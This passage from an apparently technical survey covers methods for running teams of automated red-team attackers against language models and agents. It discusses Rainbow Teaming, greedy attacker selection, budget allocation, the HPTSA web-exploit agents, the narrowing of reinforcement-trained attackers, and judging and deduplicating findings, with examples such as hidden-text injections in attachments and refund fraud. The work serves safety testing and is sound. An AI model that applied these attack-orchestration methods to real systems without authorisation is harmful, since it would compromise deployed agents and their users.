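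The cells can also store attacks for later use. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), an influential system, keeps the most effective prompt found so far in each cell of a grid. The paper used ten types of risk and ten styles of attack, for a total of 100 cells. In each round, the system picks a random prompt from the grid and a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new risk and then the new style. If the result is too similar to the original, the system discards it. Otherwise the target answers, and a judge compares this answer with the one that the destination's current prompt produced. The system then stores the prompt that produced the more unsafe answer in the destination cell.

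After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. Each cell holds one prompt, so the success rate also measures coverage, at about 92 cells out of 100. The classifier used for this figure checked only whether an answer was unsafe, so a prompt filed under fraud could count as a success by producing another kind of harm. A second classifier that did check the type of risk gave similar results.

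Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version that rewrote each prompt only within its own cell and another that wrote new prompts from scratch, and both did worse. A prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another, so attackers with separate assignments still benefit from reading one another's successful prompts. They are less likely to all imitate the same success than attackers sharing an open message board, because each rewritten prompt is meant for a specific cell. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps every prompt that meets its standard instead of one per cell, so a cell can hold several different attacks.

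### Choosing attackers that complement each other

A tester often has more candidate attackers than the budget allows. The task of choosing the group that finds the most is an example of the maximum-coverage problem. Let S<sub>i</sub> be the set of weaknesses that attacker i finds in a trial run. The tester wants a group G of at most k attackers that makes this number as large as possible:

the number of weaknesses in the union of S<sub>i</sub>, over all i in G

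A weakness counts once, however many attackers find it. An attacker's marginal gain is the number of weaknesses it finds that the attackers already in the group have missed. The greedy algorithm starts with an empty group and adds the attacker with the largest marginal gain, then recalculates the gains and repeats until the group is full.

Suppose the shop's testers try four attackers, which together find ten weaknesses:

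| Attacker | Weaknesses found | Total | Gain, round 1 | Gain, round 2 | Gain, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 6 (chosen) | | |
| Impersonation | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 (chosen) |
| False records | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attachments | 8, 9, 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 (chosen) | |

The attachments attacker finds only 3 weaknesses, the fewest of any attacker, but the algorithm chooses it second because no other attacker finds any of them. Persuasion and attachments together find 9 of the 10 weaknesses, while persuasion and impersonation, the two attackers with the highest totals, find only 7. The false-records attacker finds more than the attachments attacker but adds nothing once persuasion is in the group.

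Greedy selection can miss the best combination of attackers. Suppose attacker A finds weaknesses 1 to 4, B finds 1, 2 and 5, and C finds 3, 4 and 6. If only two can be chosen, the algorithm takes A and then either B or C, for a total of 5 weaknesses. B and C together would have found all 6.

The greedy algorithm's loss is limited, however. At any point, adding the best possible group of k attackers would close the whole gap to the best coverage, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well as that attacker, so each round shrinks the gap to at most (1 − 1/k) of its previous size. After k rounds, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> of the best coverage. For five attackers that is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, so the algorithm always reaches at least 67% of the best coverage. For larger groups, the guarantee never falls below about 63%.

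In practice, a few attackers may be nearly enough. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) applied the greedy algorithm to ten types of attack. The first type selected reached 84.8% of the attainable coverage, and the first five together reached 99.1%.

The result also depends on what the tester counts. In the *AutoPI* experiments, rewriting the seed broke 68.2% of the AgentDojo scenarios with its full budget of 601 attempts. Adding the sweep raised this only to 70.6%, but it increased the number of techniques with at least one success from 20 to 32. A tester who only wants to know how often the target breaks could reasonably skip the sweep, but it is useful for collecting varied examples to train a defence.

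Testers can adapt the method by giving severe weaknesses more weight, or by dividing each attacker's gain by the cost of running it. A harder problem is that the sets come from a trial run, in which an attacker that specialises in a rare failure may well find nothing. The algorithm will then give that attacker a gain of zero.

### Sharing out the budget

Once the attackers are chosen, the orchestrator has to decide how many attempts each one gets. Equal shares are easy to explain and guarantee that every cell is tested. However, a cell where the target has withstood a hundred attacks then gets as many new attempts as one that has just produced its first failure.

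The orchestrator can instead shift the budget towards attacks that have worked. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that records each attack's success rate, the number of queries it needs and how often it has been used. The system keeps similar statistics for combinations of attacks. Given a new test case, it looks up attacks that worked on similar earlier cases. A language model then picks the next attack, weighing those with good records against those the system has seldom tried.

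AutoRedTeamer started with four attacks and added eight more, some from research papers and some new. On 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, it succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B 82% of the time with about 14 model calls per request, plus 82 to expand its attack library. The older system PAIR succeeded 60% of the time with 26 calls. Learning from past successes makes sense here because the requests are fixed and the aim is to succeed on as many as possible with few model calls.

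Concentrating attempts where failures have already been found makes less sense when the aim is to find rare failures. Suppose a tester has 200 attempts to divide between two cells, one with a failure that appears in 30% of attempts and the other with a failure that appears in 1%. Under one rule, the tester gives each cell 100 attempts. Under a second, the tester tries each cell 10 times, then spends the remaining 180 attempts wherever those trials found failures. A third rule starts with the same trials but reserves 45 of the 180 for cells where they found none.

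| Rule | Attempts on the common failure | Attempts on the rare failure | Expected findings | Chance of finding the rare failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 | 100 | 31 | 63% |
| Follow success | 190 | 10 | 57 | 10% |
| Follow success, with a reserve | 145 | 55 | 44 | 42% |

The table shows the usual case, where the trial finds the common failure and misses the rare one. The chance that ten attempts all miss a 1% failure is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%, and under the second rule nobody tries that cell again. This rule nearly doubles the number of findings but makes the tester much less likely to learn of the rare failure. That is a bad trade if the common failure is a rude reply and the rare one is a payment to a stranger.

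*AutoPI* describes an experiment in *ASPIRE* that shows a similar effect. A search that only exploited known successes had a higher attack success rate than one that only explored (45.5% versus 40.0%), but it found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 versus 81). Training an attacker on its own successes can similarly narrow the range of attacks it tries.

The starvation can also affect test cases. *AutoRedTeamer* replaces prompts that consistently fail with new ones modelled on those that have succeeded. This keeps the test productive, but in a category where the target is nearly always safe, it could remove prompts that would eventually have drawn an unsafe response.

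One partial solution is to reward an attacker only for new weaknesses. A twentieth refund obtained through the same missing check would then add nothing to its budget. A cell with no findings would still get no extra budget, so the orchestrator also needs a reserve. It could require a minimum number of attempts in every cell before any cell gets more. It could also favour cells with weak results, as Rainbow Teaming does when it chooses where to send the next prompt.

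No reserve is large enough to show whether every cell contains a failure. An attacker needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts, or 120,000 attempts for a grid of 400 cells. Many of those attempts would be wasted because some cells contain no failure. In AutoPI's full sweep, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques appeared in no successful injection. After 50 failed attempts, the orchestrator can't tell a cell that the target always withstands from one where it fails once in a hundred tries. It makes sense to use the reserve first on the cells where a single failure would do the most damage.

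### Failures that need two specialties

Some failures appear only when two parts of a program interact, and dividing the search may assign those parts to different attackers. After dividing the Linux kernel by file, Carlini still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. The old flaw in OpenBSD also depends on a combination of mistakes. The code doesn't check one end of a range of numbers, which is usually harmless. Elsewhere it can write to an invalid memory address, but only under a condition that looks impossible. A number too large for its allotted space makes that condition possible, and the machine crashes. A specialist in missing checks might have dismissed the first mistake as harmless, and a specialist in memory errors might have dismissed the second as unreachable. The agent that found the flaw had been told to look for any vulnerability.

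Prompt injections often combine techniques too. *AutoPI* cites an analysis of curated injections in which the median example used three techniques from two classes. AutoPI's own sweep assigns one sub-technique at a time, and the paper leaves combinations to future work. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs, so even one attempt per pair would take sixteen times AutoPI's full budget for a scenario.

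Overlapping assignments catch some of these combinations. If the orchestrator divides a long list of specialties evenly among ten attackers, with no overlap, the chance that the same attacker gets any two given specialties is just under 10%. If each attacker instead gets a random half of the list, its chance of holding both is about one in four, and the chance that at least one of the ten holds both is 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 94%. However, each attacker then has five times as many specialties to cover with the same budget, and may never try combining the two that matter. When the tester already suspects a connection, assigning that pair directly uses less of the budget. The shop could tell its injection attacker to pursue refunds as well, and a record of successful combinations like AutoRedTeamer's could suggest other pairs.

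The tester can also leave part of the budget to generalists that choose where to search. Anthropic compared this approach with assigned locations in a search for vulnerabilities in open-source software. In one arrangement, independent agents each examined a preassigned section of code. In the other, 45 agents received the same instructions, a shared forum and a list of 15 projects. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. These agents started out identical but built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability.

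With Claude Mythos Preview, the free-ranging agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (about 10 per million), and the assigned agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3 per million). But the free-ranging agents had more code to search. Roughly half of their vulnerabilities were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had directed the assigned agents, and within those directories the two groups found a comparable number per token. The forum and peer review also differed between the groups, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of letting agents choose where to look.

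The overlap between the two sets of results is more useful for planning, because only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both. The assigned agents missed 254 vulnerabilities that the free-ranging agents found. The free-ranging agents used four times as many tokens but still missed 9 that the assigned agents found.

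## What makes an attacker a specialist

An orchestrator can make an attacker a refund specialist in name by assigning it to refunds. To make it better at refunds than a generalist, the tester can write more detailed instructions, supply reference documents or special tools, run the attacker on a different model, or train a model for the job. Each option changes the attacker more deeply than the previous one and usually takes more work to prepare.

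### Instructions, documents, tools and models

Instructions change what an attacker looks for and what it counts as success, but its knowledge and abilities stay the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference instructions make. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. From least to most detailed, the levels might be physical harm, loss of life, and making a particular poison. The same attacker model wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 versions, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models, making 22,500 attempts in total.

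The most general and the most specific instructions had higher success rates than those in between, and short and long instructions did better than medium ones. Instructions with examples also did better, while those that defined the harm did worse. The patterns also appeared when a frontier model served as attacker and target. However, Feffer and colleagues directly varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The other properties came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts could explain part of these properties' apparent effect.

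As with Petri, the instructions also limit which harms a test can reveal, so Feffer and colleagues call risk coverage a design decision rather than a discovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the instructions and the red team's make-up among the factors that affect which risks a test covers.

Reference documents give an attacker knowledge it can use. For example, if the refund attacker has the shop's refund policy, it can look for a real exception to exploit instead of inventing one. An attacker can also gain abilities from tools such as sqlmap, a program that automatically tests a website's inputs for a common database flaw. With sqlmap, it can try many inputs with one command.

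A different underlying model changes the attacker's knowledge, habits and the tasks it will refuse, and can add variety to the team. But a model that is willing to attack may not be good at it. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that models without their usual safety restrictions did not automatically make good attackers. They argue that attackers need training in exploiting a target's weaknesses.

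### HPTSA and its six experts

The clearest test of these parts is *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HPTSA (Hierarchical Planning and Task-Specific Agents), a system designed to break into websites without a description of the flaw. A planner explores the site and decides what to attack and on which pages. A manager then chooses an expert, reads the results, and either sends the same expert back with better instructions or tries another.

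Four of the six experts each handle one kind of web attack:

- cross-site scripting, which plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers
- SQL injection, which slips commands to the database into an input
- cross-site request forgery, which makes a logged-in user's browser carry out an action the user did not intend
- server-side template injection, which gets the server to run text inserted into a page template

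The fifth expert uses ZAP, an open-source vulnerability scanner, and the sixth is a general web hacker. All six can use a browser, a command line and files. The SQL injection expert also has sqlmap. Zhu and colleagues gave each expert five or six varied documents about its subject and adapted a common set of instructions to each kind of attack.

The benchmark consists of 14 real vulnerabilities in open-source web software, all rated medium severity or higher. They became public after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version used in the test, so the model could not have memorised them. The researchers reproduced each one by hand, then ran the agents in a sandbox and read the logs to check every success.

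HPTSA exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities within five tries, and 18% of individual tries succeeded. Zhu and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. The percentages below the first row are approximate because they come from the ratios in the paper.

| Version | Success per try | Success within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Full HPTSA | 18% | 42% |
| One generic agent in place of the experts | 9% | 21% |
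| Experts without documents | 9% | 34% |
| Experts called at random, without the planning hierarchy | 1% | 7% |
| A single GPT-4 agent | 4% | 21% |

Replacing the experts and removing the documents each cut HPTSA's success rate per try by a factor of 2.1, so the documents may account for much of the experts' advantage on this measure. Over five tries, removing the documents lowered the success rate much less than replacing the experts did. This suggests that the documents mostly made HPTSA more reliable at attacks it could already carry out sometimes, while the experts let it exploit a wider range of vulnerabilities.

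Removing the planning hierarchy cut the success rate per try by a factor of 13. Experts called at random did even worse than the single agent, so specialists were of little use unless something directed them to the right place. On one site, the manager ran the cross-site scripting expert three times. The expert stopped early on the first run, found a different flaw on the second and exploited the intended one on the third. Three runs of the SQL injection expert found no flaw but showed which administration page mattered. The manager then sent the request-forgery expert to the menus on that page, and it succeeded on its first run.

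These results come from very few successes. If each vulnerability had five tries, 18% is about 13 successes out of 70, and the version without planning had about one. HPTSA also doesn't test specialists working in parallel, because its manager calls experts as needed and uses earlier results to brief later ones. Expertise did not help when the planner and experts couldn't find the right page. For example, one vulnerability depended on an address that appeared nowhere on the website, and HPTSA never found it.

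Newer models may reduce the benefit of some of these parts. Zhu and colleagues designed HPTSA for earlier agents, which had limited context and trouble switching to a new kind of attack after one had failed. Current models can hold more text and work for longer, so one agent may now manage this switching alone. Their training may also cover common web attacks well enough that they need fewer documents. But they can still need help deciding where to look, as ARTEMIS did. Repeating the three ablations with a current model would show which parts still matter.

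### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

Training changes the model's own tendencies, so the specialism no longer depends on what is in its context. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the attacker writes several attacks for the same harmful request. Each attack i gets a reward r<sub>i</sub>, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then compares it with the rest of the group:

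A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the successful attacks more likely. The four successes get the same score whether they are four different ideas or one idea in four wordings.

A slightly more successful approach can therefore largely displace the others. Suppose an attacker starts by using two approaches equally often, one that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time. In a simplified model, each round of training sets an approach's new share of attacks in proportion to its number of successes. The better approach then makes up 60% of attacks after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. By then the attacker has almost stopped using the other approach,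 even though it would still succeed 20% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues observed a loss of variety when they used GRPO to train an attacker and a target together, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this loss did not solve it. Tava tried to reproduce the effect in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), using Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the target. In each of 12 rounds, Tava updated the attacker twice, rewarding only success, and then trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked.

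Tava measured variety by converting attacks into numerical representations of their text and calculating the average distance between attacks on the same request. Diversity retention divides this distance after training by the distance before:

retention = sum of d<sub>b</sub>(trained) / sum of d<sub>b</sub>(untrained), over requests b

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as before, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Tava ran the experiment three times and tested each attacker on 26 requests. The success rates below are for the first attack on each request, against the original version of the target.

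| Run | Diversity retained | Retained, adjusted for length | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

Attacks succeeded more often as they became less varied. Across the three runs, attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, although run 3 ended with a more even mix. Variety initially increased in two of the runs, so a short experiment could have missed the decline.

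Tava decided beforehand that retention must be clearly below 0.75 to count as a reduction, but chose when to stop training after seeing that retention had fallen below this level. This makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. The attacks also grew longer, which affects the distance measure. With lengths matched, the loss was smaller and retention was no longer clearly below 0.75, though all three runs still showed some loss.

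In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) investigated where in the training loop an attacker's range of attacks begins to narrow, including whether the target might cause this by learning to block all but a few kinds of attack. The attacker narrowed sooner when the target never changed. After 12 updates, it retained 0.50 of its diversity against the fixed target and 0.89 against a target that was also learning. After 24 updates, it retained 0.52 and 0.55, respectively. Halving the attacker's learning rate slowed the loss and left retention at 0.71.

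The reward is a more likely cause. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole at every update. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous update had succeeded. By the end of the two runs at the full learning rate, at least 80% of attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, but attacks with other openings, which the attacker had largely abandoned, still succeeded about half the time.

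Tava concludes that the narrowing probably arises between the judge's score and the attacker's next attacks. The experiment didn't try a different reward, so it can't confirm this. It also had only one run per condition, and two runs with identical settings already differed by 0.16 in retention after the second update.

Trainers can also adjust the reward to stop an attacker from learning worthless tricks. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red to get past a model's safety refusals, it rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation or similar change, as well as attacks that did not resemble a plausible user conversation. Rules like these make successful attacks better, but an attacker can still satisfy them all with one good idea.

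### Training several attackers for different regions

Quality-diversity methods, such as Rainbow Teaming, reward variety directly by looking for the best attack of each kind. Some methods don't need a grid of attack kinds prepared in advance. For example, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts attacks into "species" by how compatible their texts are.

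Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use the approach to train several attackers at once. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles of attack, for 154 cells. The system, QDRT, divides the styles among four attackers, because an attacker can more easily apply a familiar style to a new category than learn a new style. For an attack x aimed at category c and style s, the reward is

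r(c, s, x) = the average, over the target's replies, of P(category is c) × P(style is s) × P(reply is unsafe)

Judge models estimate the probabilities that an attack is unsafe, that it is in the right category, and that it uses the assigned style. Suppose a role-play specialist writes an attack with a 90% chance of being unsafe and an 80% chance of being in the right category. If the judge estimates a 90% chance that the attack is role-play, the reward is about 0.65. At 10%, the reward drops to about 0.07. An attacker therefore can't get much reward by repeating the same attack outside its assignment.

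Every 400 training steps, QDRT tests which styles each attacker produces most often and reassigns the styles. The attackers take turns, each receiving the remaining style it produces most often, so the assignments reflect abilities the attackers have developed in training. A shared archive stores the most harmful attacks for every cell, and the attackers train on both these and new attacks.

Wang and colleagues gave all the trained methods the same number of training steps and evaluations. Coverage here means the share of cells for which an attacker produced any attack.

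| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, trained mainly for success (REINFORCE) | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| One attacker, trained with a method that preserves variety (GFlowNets) | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Four attackers with assigned styles (QDRT) | 96% | 98% | 98% |

A covered cell may contain only a weak attack, so Wang and colleagues also added up the harmfulness scores of the best attack in each cell. QDRT scored between 94 and 130 out of a possible 154, and GFlowNets scored between 77 and 101. QDRT stayed ahead when a different model relabelled the styles, so its lead did not depend on how one model labelled styles such as slang or role-play. Parallel training also cut the training time from about 112 hours to 48.

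Part of the gain seems to come from having several attackers. On smaller targets, several attackers trained with only the GFlowNets method did better than one. Adding the archive improved the results, and then adding the reward for hitting an assigned cell improved them further. Adding more attackers helped less. On Gemma-2-9B, two attackers covered 96% of the cells, while four and eight both covered 98%, though the harmfulness total rose from 91 to 94 and then 100.

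A single attacker can also learn to follow assignments. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on examples labelled by category and style. When told which cell to aim for, this model covered 75% to 83% of the grid, about as much as the GFlowNets attacker. A tester could therefore get some of the benefit of specialisation by changing one model's instructions, and training separate models is worthwhile only if the additional findings justify the extra training. These attackers were built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and wrote only one-line questions, so training specialists to attack agents over many steps could give quite different results.

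### When the attacker refuses

Safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests can also stop it from attacking. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. In the HPTSA experiment, Llama 3.1 405B refused 31% of the time. Neither Llama nor Qwen 2.5 72B exploited any of the vulnerabilities, partly because they kept repeating the same failed approach.

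An attacker's refusals leave gaps in the results. Suppose an orchestrator assigns 20 attempts to a cell where the target fails 10% of the time. If all 20 reach the target, the chance of at least one failure is 88%. If the attacker refuses 17 of them, only three reach the target and the chance drops to 27%. A report that still lists 20 attempts and no findings will make the target look safe. These gaps are likely to occur where the potential harm is severe, because that is where models tend to refuse most readily.

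In the Llama Scout test described earlier, the researchers used Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge because more restrictive models refused to work on sensitive categories. According to Help Net Security, the agent that organises the attacks can also refuse, which leaves the attackers without assignments. Full tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for child safety were still in progress.

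Training can reduce refusals without removing them. *ADVERSA* trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B to attack, but only on single messages, and the model still sometimes refused in long conversations. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained one model to play both attacker and target, and found that Llama sometimes refused to attack while Qwen did not. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that reasoning models often identified the task as adversarial and censored their output, so they scored such reasoning zero.

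Some tasks draw no refusals. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models received an ordinary request for authorised penetration testing, and none refused in 400 runs. An earlier draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet, but an audit showed that all 91 supposed refusals occurred because the provider's service had run out of capacity. An orchestrator should therefore keep separate records of refusals, technical faults and attempts that reached the target. It can retry after a fault, pass a refused cell to an attacker on another model, and mark the cell untested if that attempt also fails.

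### Perspective-based reading

What human red teams look for also depends on who is in them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that crowdworkers short of time typically concentrated on risks where attacks were easy, while subject experts chose other risks and explored them in more detail. These teams differed in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a reviewer's assignment. Software engineers tested this more directly in the 1990s with perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer inspects a document from the viewpoint of someone who will use it. For example, a reviewer reading as a tester might draft test cases from a list of requirements, and one reading as a designer might sketch a design.

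*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) compared the technique with the reading methods that professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center usually used. Every statistically significant difference favored perspective-based reading, which helped more with generic documents than with documents from NASA's own field. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (2001) later tested it on program code with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, in one experiment and two replications. Two-person teams found more distinct defects with perspective-based reading than with checklists, and with less effort per defect.

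Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested whether the perspectives themselves were responsible for the benefit seen in other studies. They assigned 30 graduate students, ten per group, to read as a user, a designer or a tester. The groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. The benefit may therefore have come from giving readers a concrete task rather than from giving them different tasks. A test that compares specialist attackers only with an unprepared generalist can't separate these two explanations either. A better control would be a team of attackers that all have the same specialist instructions, documents and tools.

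## How the attackers' findings are combined

Specialists return different kinds of evidence. In the shop example, the refund attacker produced a conversation and a payment record, while the injection attacker produced an edited attachment and a log of what the agent did after reading it. The orchestrator reduced 23 findings to 18 verified findings, and then to five weaknesses. This reduction takes several steps, and each can introduce mistakes.

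| Step | Takes in | Decides | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common record | Transcripts, logs and files | What the attacker did and what failed | Leaves out a detail needed to repeat the attack |
| Reproduction | A record and a fresh copy of the target | Whether the failure is real | Rejects a real failure that occurs only sometimes |
| Duplicate removal | Verified findings | Which findings show the same weakness | Merges two weaknesses, or counts one several times |
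| Severity rating | One entry per weakness | How much harm it could do, and how easily | Rates one mild example instead of the weakness |
| Search for combinations | All weaknesses, including minor ones | Whether one makes another worse | Joins steps that don't work together |

### Records and reproduction

Suppose the refund attacker persuades the agent to send a $60 refund to a new gift card. The record should include the test case, the version of the target, the full conversation, the payment record and the judge's verdict. It should keep the attacker's explanation separate from this evidence, because the attacker may be wrong about why the attack worked. The orchestrator needs records of unsuccessful attempts too, or it can't calculate a success rate.

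*Agent Against Agent* uses a fixed format of this kind for attack strategies. Each strategy has a file that lists the target models where it has worked, where it probably would work, and where it has not been shown to work. The file also explains in two to five sentences how the strategy differs from its closest relatives. The router uses this comparison to choose between similar strategies, and it would be just as useful for recognising duplicates. But a fixed format can lose information. If it has room for only one technique, a finding that depended on three will look like a much simpler attack.

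Next, the orchestrator replays the attack on a fresh copy of the agent. One replay isn't enough, because the agent's output varies. A failure that occurs in 30% of replays has a 34% chance (0.7<sup>3</sup>) of not appearing in three replays and a 3% chance of not appearing in ten. The record should therefore give a count, such as three failures in ten replays.

Replaying an attack tests the target but not the judge. If the judge mistakes a promise of a refund for an actual refund, it will probably make the same mistake on every replay. Checking the payment records would catch this error. Even a real event may be harmless, as with the web pages that got through ARTEMIS's triage.

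### The combined success rate

When several attackers work on the same test cases, the combined success rate is the share of cases in which at least one of them made the target fail. Let y<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if attacker i succeeded on case j, and 0 otherwise. For N cases,

combined success rate = (1/N) × the sum, over all cases j, of the largest y<sub>ij</sub> for any attacker i

Suppose three attackers each try the same five cases:

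| Test case | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | Success | | Yes |
| 2 | Success | Success | | Yes |
| 3 | | | Success | Yes |
| 4 | | | | No |
| 5 | | | | No |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

The average of the three rates is 33%, which is lower than what attacker A achieved alone. Their sum is 100%, because it counts cases 1 and 2 twice. Treating the attackers as independent gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 71%, which is also wrong because A and B succeed on the same cases. If B had succeeded on cases 4 and 5 instead, each attacker's rate would be the same, but the combined rate would be 100%. The separate rates show only that the combined rate is at least as high as the best of them and no higher than their sum. To calculate it exactly, the orchestrator needs every attacker's result on every case.

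Researchers who study image classifiers have scored attacks this way for years. A small change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and many defences against such changes looked strong only because their developers had tested them poorly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two use the classifier's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output, to push the image towards a wrong label. Another looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the last makes random changes without using gradients. The classifier fails on an image if any attack succeeds.

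Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack's four attacks on 49 published classifiers and found lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported in all but one case. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight of them. One classifier, by Xiao and colleagues, labelled 79.28% of unaltered images correctly. The smallest-change attack changed none of its correct answers, while the other three lowered accuracy to 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%. Counting an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all four attacks gave an accuracy of 18.50%, whereas averaging the four accuracies would have given 43%.

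Adding attacks doesn't always help this much. Against a classifier by Carmon and colleagues, the best single attack lowered accuracy to 59.54%, and all four together lowered it to 59.53%. But a tester could not easily have known which attacks to leave out, because random search was the weakest of the four against this classifier and the strongest against the one by Xiao and colleagues.

AutoAttack became widely used. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a leaderboard that used it to rate more than 120 defences, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls it a popular benchmark. Because AutoAttack uses a fixed set of attacks, its scores are comparable. Adding an attacker can raise the combined success rate but never lower it, so a rate for ten attackers is not comparable with a rate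 for one.

### Why more attackers need a better judge

AutoAttack can safely score each image by its worst result because it can check exactly whether the label changed. A language model that judges transcripts makes mistakes, and these accumulate when one success is enough to fail a test case. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe transcripts, at random. A case that the target always handles safely then has a 5% chance of counting as a failure with one attacker, but about 40% with ten, because 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40.

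False alarms can also outnumber real failures when failures are rare. If 10 of the attackers' 1,000 transcripts contain a real failure, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 9 real failures and about 50 false alarms.

| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 10 | 9 |
| No failure | 990 | About 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | About 59 |

Only about 15% of the flagged transcripts are real failures, so a person has to read 59 transcripts to find nine.

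Suppose the testers double the number of attackers, and the second thousand transcripts contain the same ten failures. The judge again flags nine real failures and about 50 safe transcripts. If its misses are random, it will probably catch the failure it missed the first time, so the second batch adds an average of 0.9 new failures. If it missed that failure because it can't detect it, the second batch adds none. In both cases, the testers must read about 117 flagged transcripts to find at most ten failures. If the second batch had contained ten new failures, the same amount of reading would have found about nine more.

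A second round of judging can remove many false alarms. In AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), automated attackers made hundreds of thousands of attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three judge models then re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. In the example above, a panel of three judges, each with the first judge's error rates, would keep nearly all nine real failures and, on average, fewer than one of the 50 false alarms. This assumes the judges' errors are independent, which is optimistic because a misleading transcript may fool all of them. A panel that reads only flagged transcripts also can't recover the real failure that the first judge missed.

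### Three ways to recognise a duplicate

The number of distinct findings depends on what the tester compares. Suppose the shop's attackers return these six:

1. A customer claims that the shop's records are wrong and gets a refund.
2. Another attacker sends exactly the same message and gets a refund.
3. A customer makes the same claim in different words, about another order, and gets a refund.
4. A customer poses as a store manager and gets a refund.
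5. Hidden text in an attachment makes the agent issue a refund.
6. Hidden text in an attachment makes the agent email out another customer's address.

| Comparison | Findings grouped together | Distinct findings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 1 and 2 | 5 |
| Technique | 1, 2 and 3; 5 and 6 | 3 |
| Underlying cause | 1 to 5 | 2 |

Comparing text takes little computation, even for a very large collection. In *SoK*, the paper that introduced the PIATLAS taxonomy, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) converted twenty public datasets of prompt injections into one format and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. But exact matching misses copies that differ only by an order number or an extra comma.

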